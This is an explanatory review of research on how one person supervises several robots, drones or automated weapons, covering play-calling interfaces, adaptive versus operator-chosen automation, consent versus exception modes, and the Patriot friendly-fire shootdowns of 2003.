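Another experiment asked how much control over individual robots a person needs when managing a team. Thirty people planned routes for three robots that had to cross dangerous ground and reach three places, either at the same time or in a set order. Each person used four displays:

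- **Graph:** the risk to each robot at each possible arrival time.
- **Map:** the dangerous areas and the possible paths, which people could change one robot at a time.
- **Times:** only the arrival times that the team could achieve.
- **Costs:** bars showing the risk to each robot and to the team, which people could drag up or down.

Whenever someone changed a path or a cost, the software adjusted the other robots so that the team still met the timing rules. People rated the map as significantly harder to use, and with it they clicked more and chose significantly riskier plans. They were faster with the map only when some areas were off limits.

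Goodrich and colleagues conclude that a person managing a team of robots may do better by adjusting the terms of the team's coordination, such as timing and risk, than by adjusting each robot's path. The test somewhat favoured this conclusion because it scored people on total risk, which the graph and the cost bars displayed directly. The paper acknowledges that a real supervisor might accept more total risk to protect one robot, a priority the score leaves out. The researchers suggest making all four kinds of information available and using whichever suits the mission.

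### Air, ground and sea vehicles together

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's IMPACT control station applies play-calling to a more realistic job. One operator defends a simulated base with unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes how the station's programs respond when the operator calls for air surveillance of a building. One program recommends a vehicle, based on travel time, fuel use and similar factors. Another plans a route that avoids no-fly zones. A third monitors the play and alerts the operator if, for example, the vehicle will arrive late.

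With several plays running, the operator also has to remember why she called each one. IMPACT's Task Manager lists jobs by priority and shows whether the operator or a teammate is responsible for each. In an evaluation with 24 people, half worked with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one, and each teammate had their own vehicles. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the Task Manager an average of 4.38 for its overall look and feel and 4.42 for making their next steps clear.

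However, they wanted to see each task's progress without opening another window. They also wanted a clearer connection between each task and its plays, and a quicker way to see who was doing what. Frost and colleagues redesigned the display to give each task and its plays the same colour and to sort tasks into columns by person, but the redesign still needed testing.

The complaints are more informative than the high ratings for the task list, which don't show that calling plays helps people defend a base. The complaints show that delegation creates its own demands on situation awareness. A supervisor who sends a vehicle to a building by hand knows why it is there. But if she called a play ten minutes ago and the software chose the vehicle, she may have to look up which vehicle went and what it was meant to find.

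Frost and colleagues also planned to study how one operator could borrow another's vehicle for a fixed period or a particular task. With a fixed period, control of North would return to the operator even if the officer forgot to release it.

### Can choosing how to delegate cost more than it saves?

The most obvious objection to flexible delegation is that a supervisor who is already short of time has to decide what to delegate, to which vehicles and in how much detail. Parasuraman, one of the idea's proponents, and his coauthors Barnes and Cosenzo warn in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (2007) that these decisions could create enough work to cancel the benefits. They call the RoboFlag evidence preliminary and say that researchers need to find out whether the benefits persist under high workload and stress.

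A rough calculation shows when the choice pays off. Suppose the operator needs 20 seconds to instruct each aircraft by hand, so four aircraft take 80 seconds. Choosing and calling a play takes 30 seconds in total. If the play turns out to be unsuitable, she needs ten seconds per aircraft to work out what it is doing and 20 more to instruct it by hand, or 120 seconds for all four. If p is the chance that the play is unsuitable, then:

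Expected time with the play = 30 + 120p

This is less than 80 seconds if p is below about 42 per cent. With eight aircraft, the limit rises to about 54 per cent, because calling the play still takes 30 seconds, while manual instructions now take 160. A larger team therefore makes plays more attractive, as long as choosing one stays quick. If choosing from the longer list of options takes her an extra minute, the limit falls to about 29 per cent.

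The calculation covers only her time, and she could also lose an aircraft by using an unsuitable play. But it suggests how the RoboFlag results could be consistent with the case for plays. People with large teams may benefit from a short list of good plays, even if they no longer benefit from being able to combine every kind of command with every group of robots.

Miller replies that the supervisor can choose how much effort to put into delegating. When she is busy, she can call a play with a few selections, and when she has time, she can specify every waypoint. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo add that she can make some of the choices before the mission, by setting the conditions under which the automation will act. The second experiment in RoboFlag supports Miller's reply, since people did best when they had both plays and manual control, and their workload was only slightly higher. But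 this works only if a busy person recognises that she is busy and picks the short method. Users of Cummings and Mitchell's "active" software didn't manage this and kept rearranging future attacks while other aircraft needed help.

Changing from one strategy to another may also take time. *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, 2007) lists slow task switching and workload as possible drawbacks of delegation. It proposes an interface that partly adapts itself to the operator's needs, but reports no test results. If a RoboFlag player has sent all her robots to attack and the opponents attack too, she has to notice that her plan no longer fits, choose another and decide which robots to recall. An interface that lets her call the new play quickly helps only with the last of these steps.

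In Crandall and colleagues' experiment, the "zone defense" players stopped looking after every robot when the mazes became complex, which shows that people can change strategy under load without prompting. Goodrich and colleagues discuss the same experiment and conclude that an interface should let people move between managing robots individually and as a group. The experiment didn't measure how long people took to make the switch.

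### When no play fits

Designers write plays for the situations they expect. If North finds a trail of wreckage 20 miles long, a play for photographing a single target or searching a square sector won't help much. In a real example, the players thought of the zone defence themselves and could carry it out because the interface let them direct single robots. An interface that offered only the designers' plays might have prevented it.

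The first RoboFlag experiment showed that delegation can help when the situation is uncertain. However, the uncertainty was limited, because the designers knew when they wrote the plays that the opponents might attack or defend. The result supports using plays when nobody knows which of several familiar situations will arise, but it is weak evidence about situations nobody has anticipated.

Proponents can reply that an operator can add a requirement to a play, change part of the plan or take direct control. The planner can also warn her when a plan won't work, for example because the target is beyond the aircraft's range. But it can detect only problems that its model includes. If the model doesn't include ice on the wings, the planner may approve a route through freezing cloud. Priorities cover more unexpected events than plays do, but they have a similar gap. If a scoring rule counts only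 beaches and minutes, investigating smoke from a hill won't improve West's score.

The operator therefore has to notice when the software's choice is wrong. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment by Rovira and others that suggests she often won't. Participants in a simulated battle had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. Some received only information about the possible pairings, such as distances. Others received either a ranked list of options, only the best three, or a single recommendation. When the advice was right, the single recommendation improved accuracy most, and reliable recommendations also made people faster. When it was wrong, accuracy fell sharply for those who received ranked or recommended options, but not for those given only information. The harm was greater when the advice was right 80 per cent of the time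 than when it was right 60 per cent.

An IMPACT operator who accepts a recommended vehicle is in a similar position. If she could see the travel times and fuel levels of the alternatives, she might catch a bad choice, though she would need time to read the figures. The information helped Rovira's participants partly because they had to make the decision themselves.

People also have to notice when a play goes wrong during the flight, and alerts can help with this. In another of Goodrich and colleagues' experiments, 16 people guided a robot through a maze while doing arithmetic. They sometimes steered it directly and sometimes laid out a path for it to follow. The robot occasionally got stuck. Without an alert, people were significantly slower to deal with a stopped robot when they had given it a path than when they were steering it. With a sound and a flashing icon, the difference disappeared.

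A computer can easily detect that a robot has stopped, and the alert required no understanding of the mission. But a monitor that checks only whether an aircraft is moving, on schedule and within its limits will not detect that it is photographing the wrong beach.

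## Who should decide when control shifts, the person or the machine?

An operator who is falling behind can reduce her workload by giving her aircraft more autonomy, but only if she notices the problem and has time to change the settings. Adaptable automation relies on her to do both. Adaptive automation detects the problem and changes the settings itself, but it may do so when she doesn't expect or want it to.

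### The argument for each side

Suppose a squall arrives while South, East and West are all under management by consent, and the operator needs ten seconds to move one aircraft to management by exception. Changing all three takes her half a minute, during which she answers no requests, and this delay comes when she has the least time to spare. Software could change the settings at once.

Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, called a system "clumsy" if it added work when people were already busy. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo) gives the example of a late runway change that forces pilots to reprogram the flight computer in the last minutes of a descent. An operator who has to reassign work in a squall is in much the same position.

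One argument for leaving the decision to the operator is that the software can change what her silence means without her noticing. Suppose she is studying North's picture when the software moves West from consent, where it acts only if she approves, to exception, where it acts unless she objects. West then proposes a new course. She ignores the proposal because she believes West will wait, and thirty seconds later it turns. She is still responsible for the turn, although she never gave West the authority to make it.

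Billings and Woods warned in 1994 that users might be unable to predict what an adaptive system would do. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo add that operators who are proud of their manual skill may refuse to let a computer decide when they can use it. They describe the choice as a trade-off between unpredictability if the machine decides and extra workload if the person does. They also note that several simulation studies did not find the expected harm to situation awareness, though real operations might differ.

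Changing the level of automation can cause confusion whether the person or the machine does it. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, review a series of US Air Force experiments in which people assigned new photography tasks to several simulated aircraft and then rerouted the aircraft. People finished both jobs faster when the two had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. Similar levels also worked better in a harder version. Ruff and Calhoun suspect that people with mixed levels acted on mistaken beliefs about which level was in force. Software that adjusts the level for each task separately could therefore cause enough confusion to cancel its benefits.

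### Four kinds of trigger

An adaptive system needs a trigger, a rule for when to change the settings. Researchers have proposed four main kinds, which designers can combine. The examples in the table are invented.

| Trigger | A possible rule for the search | How it can misfire |
|---|---|---|
| Event | When two battery warnings are open, aircraft may turn for home without approval | It fires although the operator is coping, or does nothing in an emergency that nobody listed |
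| Measured performance | When she answers fewer than half her requests on time, the software takes over some of them | It fires only after her performance has suffered |
| Physiology | When her heart rate passes a limit, the software takes over | Her heart is racing because she has just found the boat |
| Model of the operator | The software takes over from minute 20 to minute 30, when the model predicts overload | The squall comes at minute 40, or this operator is faster than the average one in the model |

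An event trigger is the easiest to predict, and it can work well if the event is a good guide to load. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a study by Hilburn and others in which military air traffic controllers had an aid that worked out descent paths. Pupil and heart measurements indicated lower workload when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always available or came on only in light traffic. An aid that is always present also needs attention, which may be why workload was lower when the aid was limited to heavy traffic.

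The other triggers are meant to track the operator's own state. Performance measures can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to register a change, and collecting them may mean giving a busy person another task. Physiological measures respond faster, but in 2007 nobody had reliably shown that they were suitable for rugged field conditions. A model needs no measurements during the mission, but small changes in the operator or the weather can make its predictions wrong.

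### When help arrives late

In this invented case, software checks every four minutes how busy the operator has been. If she was busy more than 70 per cent of the time, it puts all four aircraft under exception; otherwise, it puts them under consent. A squall begins at minute 4 and ends at minute 16.

| Minutes | Weather | Setting | Share of time busy | What the software does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
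| 0–4 | Calm | Consent | 40% | Keeps consent |
| 4–8 | Squall | Consent | 100% | Changes to exception |
| 8–12 | Squall | Exception | 50% | Changes back to consent |
| 12–16 | Squall | Consent | 100% | Changes to exception |
| 16–20 | Calm | Exception | 20% | Changes back to consent |

The operator has no help for the first four minutes of the squall. The help then works so well that the software withdraws it, and the overload returns. By the time she gets help again, the squall has passed, and the aircraft act without her approval while she has almost nothing to do. If a proposal is open at minute 8 or minute 12, the effect of her silence also changes from rejecting it to approving it, or the reverse.

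Two separate thresholds would stop the software from switching back and forth. If it changed to exception above 70 per cent and went back to consent only below 30 per cent, the aircraft would stay under exception from minute 8 to minute 20. Checking every minute would bring the help sooner, which separate thresholds would not. But a single minute might contain only one or two requests, so chance alone could trigger a change.

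### An aid that came on when people needed it

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser, 2009) tested a performance trigger with 16 people. Each person supervised one simulated drone and one ground vehicle in twelve five-minute missions. They identified 20 targets in the drone's pictures, dealt with seven stops by the ground vehicle and responded to radio messages that used their call sign. They also had to press a key whenever they noticed an icon move on the map. Four icons moved in each half of the mission, and the researchers used the share a person noticed as a sign of situation awareness.

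In some missions, people had no aid. In others, software took over target identification halfway through, regardless of how well the person was doing. With the adaptive aid, the same software took over at the same point, but only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the first four moves. The table gives results from after the halfway point, except for workload, which people rated at the end for the whole mission.

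| | No aid | Fixed aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

People noticed about a third more moves with the adaptive aid than with the fixed one. (The article gives this gain as both 54 and 34 per cent, but its averages support the lower figure.) They also reported less workload and responded to more radio calls. The difference between the two aids on the questions was not statistically significant.

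These results show convincingly that the aid was better than no aid, but they are weak evidence for letting the machine adapt the aid to the person, because the adaptive and fixed aids were almost the same. The rule withheld the adaptive aid in only four of its 64 missions. In the other 60, people got the same help at the same moment as they did with the fixed aid, so better timing can't explain why they did better in those missions. The statistical results were also the same when the researchers left out the people who had not received the aid. The order of the missions varied from person to person, so practice is not an obvious explanation either.

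It also left out the hardest parts of the problem. People got a spoken and written message when the aid was coming on, and the aid then stayed on until the end of the mission, so control never shifted back.

The trigger rested on only four observations. Someone who notices half of all moves in the long run has a 31 per cent chance of noticing at most one of four, and so of getting help that the rule was not meant to give. If they notice only 30 per cent, there is a 35 per cent chance that they will notice at least two of the four and get no help. A longer test would reduce these errors but delay the trigger.

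### Does it matter why the setting changes?

In the Air Force series, the software scored people on five kinds of task and adjusted the level of automation for one, analysing images. According to Ruff and Calhoun, people did better on that task and on others than when the level stayed constant, and they preferred the changing level. The software raised the level more often than it lowered it. Ruff and Calhoun think the automation itself improved people's scores, which made the conditions for lowering the level harder to meet. With a second version that made it easier to lower the level, people spent more time at lower levels and still analysed images faster and more accurately than with a constant level.

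Perhaps any change in the level of automation would have made people more alert. *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 24 people in two groups. The level changed with performance in one group and as time passed in the other. The groups did not differ significantly in performance, although the level changed significantly more often in the group where it depended on performance.

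The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate benefit, and the unequal number of changes makes the comparison harder to interpret. The researchers recommend a follow-up with paired participants, in which one person receives the same changes as the other, regardless of their own performance. For now, there is stronger evidence that adaptive automation helps than that it helps by responding to the operator.

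### The two arrangements compared

Another experiment in the series compared adaptive and adaptable control by having the same people work under both. In some trials, the software changed the level of automation for image analysis according to their performance, and in others they could change it themselves at any time.

Ruff and Calhoun found that when people chose the level themselves, they were slightly better at noticing changes on the display but took slightly longer to analyse images. Choosing may have kept them more involved, and the slower analysis fits the argument that choosing takes work. Neither difference is large enough to settle the dispute.

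The participants' choices may be more informative. Highly extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level of automation, at which the software acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted participants tended to choose a level that required their consent. If temperament guides the choice this strongly, people may not be choosing the level that best suits their workload. The experiment did not test whether participants did better at the level they chose, so it cannot show whether each person knew which arrangement suited them, as defenders of adaptable control could argue.

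Better controls could reduce the effort of choosing. In a small Air Force test, operators shaped an aircraft's future flight path by bending a line on the map, which typically took less than a minute. This required about 90 per cent less of their attention time than the estimate for flying the path by hand. If delegating is that quick, there is less reason for the machine to do it for the operator.

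### Consent, exception and the quality of the advice

Whether the extraverts were right to prefer management by exception depends partly on how often the software was wrong. In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) studied both the level of automation and the fidelity of the decision aid in an experiment on supervising several simulated aircraft.

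Suppose the software makes 100 proposals, and the operator has time to check 60 and correctly approves or rejects each one. The other 40 go ahead unchecked under management by exception, where the software acts unless the operator objects, but they wait under management by consent, where the software needs approval first.

| Accuracy of the software | Wrong actions under exception | Correct actions delayed under consent |
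|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | 38 |
| 80% | 8 | 32 |

At 95 per cent accuracy, exception is better if a wrong action does less than 19 times as much harm as a delay. At 80 per cent, the limit falls to four times. A trigger that moves aircraft to exception whenever the operator is busy doesn't account for accuracy or relative harm. It could suit West's battery decisions but not its judgement of what it has photographed, even though the operator is equally busy in both cases.

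### How often should the software propose a new plan?

Software can also overload a person by asking for approval too often. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) studied this with a network of simulated vehicles that divided tasks among themselves. The operator approved the overall task list, and the vehicles worked from the last approved list until the operator approved a new one.

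When the software had a better plan, a green button lit up and a sound played, at most once every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the session. The operator could accept the plan, reject it or try to edit it, and could ask for a new one at any time. More frequent prompts raised workload and made both the operators and the vehicles perform worse. If considering a plan takes ten seconds, prompts take up a third of the operator's time when they come every 30 seconds and about 8 per cent when they come every two minutes.

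At least a third of the operators did not follow the planning software's pace. Cummings and colleagues found that operators who ignored its prompts and rapidly changed plans themselves increased their own workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Those who cooperated with the software performed better and had a lower workload. Cooperation may not explain the difference, because people with video game experience tended to cooperate more and might have done well anyway. Still, the finding weakens the assumption that an overloaded person will naturally choose a slower pace.

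In a follow-up, *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) gave 29 people a dial to set how often they were prompted. Each of three 15-minute sessions started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, and people could change the interval to anything from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. The dial changed only how often the vehicles interrupted, not how independent they were.

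| Starting interval | People who never changed it | Average final interval | Median final interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 71 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 81 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 94 seconds | 69 seconds |

Clare and colleagues conclude that operators, who could choose the interval between prompts, successfully regulated how often they switched tasks and so moderated their workload. Yet the designer's starting interval significantly affected the intervals they chose, and starting with more frequent prompts led to significantly worse performance.

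Maere, Clare and Cummings appear to describe the same experiment in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, but they put more weight on personal preference, reporting that people favoured particular intervals whatever interval they started with. Both descriptions fit the averages, which moved closer together but stayed different. Maere and colleagues also found that more replanning led the vehicles to destroy more targets but track them less well, so no single pace was best for every part of the mission.

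### Matching reviews to the operator's capacity

A fixed interval doesn't account for what else the operator is doing. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes a system for submarines that accounts for the operator's other work. A technician on watch helps to operate the combat systems and, under the proposal, also monitors the security of nearly a thousand devices on the submarine's network. AI software flags suspicious activity and gives its reasoning step by step, faster than anyone can read it. Most systems send a person the riskiest cases without adjusting for how much that person can review at the time.

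Conklin and colleagues would estimate the workload in the control room from data that the submarine already records. The estimate is high if there is a torpedo in the water, a man overboard, more than 15 tracked vessels nearby, or at least three manoeuvres in the past hour. A separate estimate of exposure to attack rises when the submarine is communicating with the outside world. The software combines both estimates with the risk of each case.

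| Situation | Estimated workload | Exposure to attack | Effect on the technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine communications | Low | High | More cases reach them |
| Evading a torpedo with no outside connection | High | Low | The software holds back low-value alerts |
| Both at once | High | High | The result depends on the importance of the alert and whether experts ashore can help |

The software can handle each case itself and keep a record, have the technician check the riskiest step, request a full review, or send the case ashore if a connection is available. The technician therefore has fewer and shorter reviews at the busiest times.

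Conklin and colleagues propose this system but report no experiment. Their central claim, which they call a hypothesis, is that data about the submarine's surroundings can predict how much worse people become at reviewing. They also say their thresholds need calibration. The system would not measure the technician's own workload, so it would give the same estimate for a rested technician and a tired one.

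An attacker might also exploit software that holds back alerts when the technician seems overloaded. Conklin and colleagues list alert volume among the signs of low capacity, but elsewhere they warn that an attacker may be able to influence it. If a flood of false alerts could make the technician appear overloaded, the software might hold back the alerts that would expose the intrusion. Their rule offers some protection, because high exposure lowers the threshold for sending cases to the technician.

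People who see fewer cases may start approving the software's conclusions without thinking. To prevent this, the software would keep every case it handled for later inspection and regularly send the technician a sample to review. Those samples add work, so the system would have to choose carefully when to send them.

### Splitting the decision

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend starting with adaptive systems that leave authority with the operator. The software could ask her permission to take over a task, or tell her that it will do so unless she objects. These options apply consent and exception to the change of settings itself, and they have the same weaknesses. An overloaded operator may never answer the request. If the software goes ahead without an answer, she gets help but may be as surprised as if it had sent no message.

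*The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a thesis, was designed to compare suggested changes in automation with compulsory ones. The hypothesis was that compulsory changes would suit analysis and decision-making, but that people would do better with some control over changes to the automation of gathering information and carrying out actions. One reason for caution about suggestions was that accepting them takes extra work.

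The operator can avoid much of that work by setting limits before the flight. For example, she might let any aircraft with less than 25 per cent charge turn for home without her approval when two battery warnings are open at once, but require approval for every other change. The software then determines when control shifts, under rules she has set. The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, which passed simulator and flight tests, similarly let helicopter crews assign work to automation under set conditions. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo would also let software carry out specific safety responses without permission when the crew's protection depends on them.

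Like any event trigger, such a limit can miss an emergency. The operator may also forget a rule she chose three hours earlier and be surprised when the aircraft turns, even though she authorised it. A display showing who is responsible for each task would help. *Best of Both Worlds Design and Evaluation of an Adaptive Delegation Interface* (De Visser, Kidwell and colleagues, 2013) describes an interface for several drones that combines delegation, as in Playbook, with automatic adaptation. Its users accurately remembered who was responsible for each role, and their trust was well matched to the automation. This partly answers the worry about surprise, but the study was designed to test understanding and trust, not whether adaptation made missions more successful.

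The software can use one rule to take work from the operator and a different rule to give it back. In the squall, it could have moved the aircraft to exception by itself, then waited for her to return them to consent. That would have stopped the swinging and kept her from getting four aircraft back while she was still overloaded. But she might also have left them under exception for the rest of the night, just as 12 of the 29 people who started with a prompt every 30 seconds never touched the dial.

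## What happened when one crew supervised several systems in real operations?

The 29 people with the dial supervised simulated vehicles for 15 minutes at a time, and a bad choice only lost them points. In real operations, crews work for weeks, equipment breaks, and a wrong setting can kill someone. The evidence is also harder to interpret, because researchers can't repeat a war with different controls and compare the results.

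The table compares how four arrangements divided the work.

| | Who commands what | How many systems one person has |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile batteries, 2003 | A crew in a van runs its own battery, and a battalion officer gives orders to several batteries | One radar and about eight launchers per crew; normally six batteries per battalion |
| Predator drones with Multi-Aircraft Control | One pilot flies all the aircraft, and a sensor operator works each aircraft's camera | Up to four aircraft per pilot, one per sensor operator |
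| OFFSET robot swarm, 2021 | One commander gives orders to the whole swarm, and software can choose which robots carry them out | 81 to 93 real robots on the main test days, plus at least 30 simulated ones |
| Driverless cars with remote assistance | Each car drives itself and asks a person for advice when it needs it | No fixed number, if any assistant can answer any car |

### Patriot's two modes

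Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Three people work in a battery's control van, according to AFCENT, the US Air Force's command for the Middle East: a tactical control officer, an assistant and a communications specialist. A normal battalion has six batteries, according to the Army manual *FM-44-15-1*. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army commanded the batteries, but an operations centre led by the US Air Force had tactical control of all air defence.

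Hawley (2017), a psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the Patriot missile system, describes two modes of operation in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode (management by consent), the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode (management by exception), it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where many friendly aircraft fly, and the Army at first told crews not to use the mode. But people could not carry out every step of intercepting a ballistic missile in time, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Hawley says the crews' apparent success led the Army to trust the mode too much. He also complains that it had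 few points at which an operator could influence a decision without taking over completely.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and at least eight of the engagements succeeded. But Patriots also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

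Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calculates that two of 11 engagements by US batteries, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the rate per sortie was about one in 20,000. Much of the problem is that the batteries engaged few targets but saw many friendly aircraft, so even a very low error rate could make a large share of their engagements mistakes. If each of the roughly 60 batteries had seen every sortie once, they would have had about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friend for an enemy, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistakes. The real number of sightings is unknown, but the Defense Science Board also thought it could be in the millions.

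### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for ballistic missiles when the software misclassified a Tornado jet, descending towards its own base, as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not show, and the crew fired at it.

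The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The crew could fire in self-defence without asking permission, but it was poorly equipped to use that authority. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It also lacked the codes for a second identification system that all coalition aircraft used. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent matched that definition.

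Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The British inquiry gives about one minute, and Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes, but that covers the time from the wrong classification to the aircraft's destruction, including the missile's flight. The two shorter figures may start from different moments, but they suggest different remedies. A crew with a minute and a working radio might have been able to ask the battalion about the aircraft, while a crew with ten seconds could do little more than follow its training.

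That training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. However, waiting would have been dangerous if the threat had been real.

According to slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), failing to fire at a ballistic missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft could kill fewer than ten. Suppose a missed ballistic missile would kill 1,000 people and a friendly aircraft carries two. To minimise expected deaths, a crew should fire if the chance that the threat is real exceeds about 0.2 per cent. An anti-radiation missile mainly threatens the battery itself. If it would kill the three people in the battery's van, the threshold rises to 40 per cent. A habit of firing early, learned from ballistic missiles,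 may therefore be a bad guide to other threats.

An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) supports this explanation. According to the briefing, Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of everything else in the air.

According to the British account, the crew launched the missile. If so, the shot already had the human approval that many people would propose as the remedy, known as management by consent. That approval added little protection because the crew relied on the software's classification and had almost no independent information to check it against. The US military's investigation found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

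### The order that fired a missile

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second look before any battery fired, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. The table, based on Hawley's account, shows what each combination of settings did.

| Engagement mode | Launchers | What happens when the software detects a ballistic missile |
|---|---|---|
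| Semi-automatic | Standby | No missile can leave |
| Semi-automatic | Ready | The system waits for an operator's approval |
| Automatic | Standby | No missile can leave until someone makes a launcher ready |
| Automatic | Ready | The system fires unless an operator stops it |

Interference between radars then created a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and its missile destroyed an F/A-18.

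The new procedure had left the launcher setting as the only safeguard, and the director removed it without realising that nothing else would prevent a launch. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. His mistake resembles the B-29 handover in which a gunner received a turret with his thumb already on the trigger. In both cases, one person changed who or what could fire without knowing the state of a second control elsewhere. A display of both settings at the battalion would have addressed this, as would a rule that returning a launcher to ready also returned the battery to semi-automatic mode.

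According to the earlier reports, the software misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Hawley later gave a slightly different account, in which the interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18 nearby. If so, the crew may never have known it was shooting at an aircraft.

An Army board nevertheless recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the board knew things that the director had to work out in seconds. The director had the authority to stop the missile, but that was of little use if he didn't understand that anything had gone wrong.

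### Taking authority away

The Air Force then barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This prevented a repeat of either accident, but it also made the batteries much less useful. According to the MIT slides, one type of Iraqi missile flew for three to four minutes and another for six to seven. A battery had to detect the missile, get permission to fire and hit it within that time, which Hawley considers often impractical. No more ballistic missiles came, so the new rule was never tested during the war. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

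The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over what a battery does. It also criticised poor identification equipment and weak links between Patriot and other air defence systems, both of which would have limited any operator. Hawley agrees that operators need more control but doubts that people can watch a nearly automatic system for long periods and intervene well. He quotes the general who commissioned his investigation describing the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley would keep the automatic mode for mass missile attacks, when operators who checked every shot could fall behind.

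He wants longer training on difficult cases, because a poorly trained crew leaves the machine fully automatic in practice. US policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but he says this could mean just having somebody sit at the console. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an operator's presence doesn't prove oversight of newer systems either.

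The Army tested new Patriot software together with a larger battalion coordination centre, because it believed two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone. According to Hawley's 2007 report, errors like those in Iraq were still too common during the test. The test crews had completed their training sessions without reaching the required standard, so the results can't show how well the new arrangement would work with skilled people.

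Two accidents are too few to show which cause mattered most, and the Defense Science Board's full report is classified. Hawley's explanation deserves more weight than most accounts written after an accident because he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992. But he admits that specialists like him can predict the kinds of error much better than when or how often they will happen. Human supervision failed in both accidents, but we can't tell how often it worked without knowing how many times crews refused to fire on friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified.

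### One pilot and four Predators

Multi-Aircraft Control was a US Air Force ground station that let one pilot fly up to four Predator drones. In tests one September, pilots flew two aircraft at once for two days and four at once for the next two, according to DefenceTalk's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*.

One pilot supervised four Predators with the help of four sensor operators, one for each aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now, the Predator Four-Ship*. The pilot could attack a target with one aircraft while the other three circled. The four aircraft needed five people instead of the eight needed if each had its own pilot, which is a useful saving but a smaller one than "one person, four drones" suggests.

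A later report in Air & Space Forces Magazine describes how the Air Force hoped to divide the work between pilots and sensor operators. Lieutenant General Donald Hoffman said sensor operators could handle simple jobs, such as watching a site once the aircraft had arrived, and that the pilot could easily take over for an airstrike. At the time, the Air Force had one such console, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada.

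The plan works well if only one aircraft at a time needs the pilot. If a second crew finds a target during an attack, the pilot has to leave one aircraft waiting or pass it to another pilot. A sensor operator can keep the camera pointed at the target, but the aircraft still needs a pilot to manoeuvre or fire.

If each of the four aircraft needs the pilot a tenth of the time, independently of the others, at least two will need him at once about 5 per cent of the time, or one hour in a 20-hour mission. If each needs him a quarter of the time, this rises to 26 per cent, or more than five hours. These estimates are probably too low, because aircraft watching the same group of people are likely to need him at the same time.

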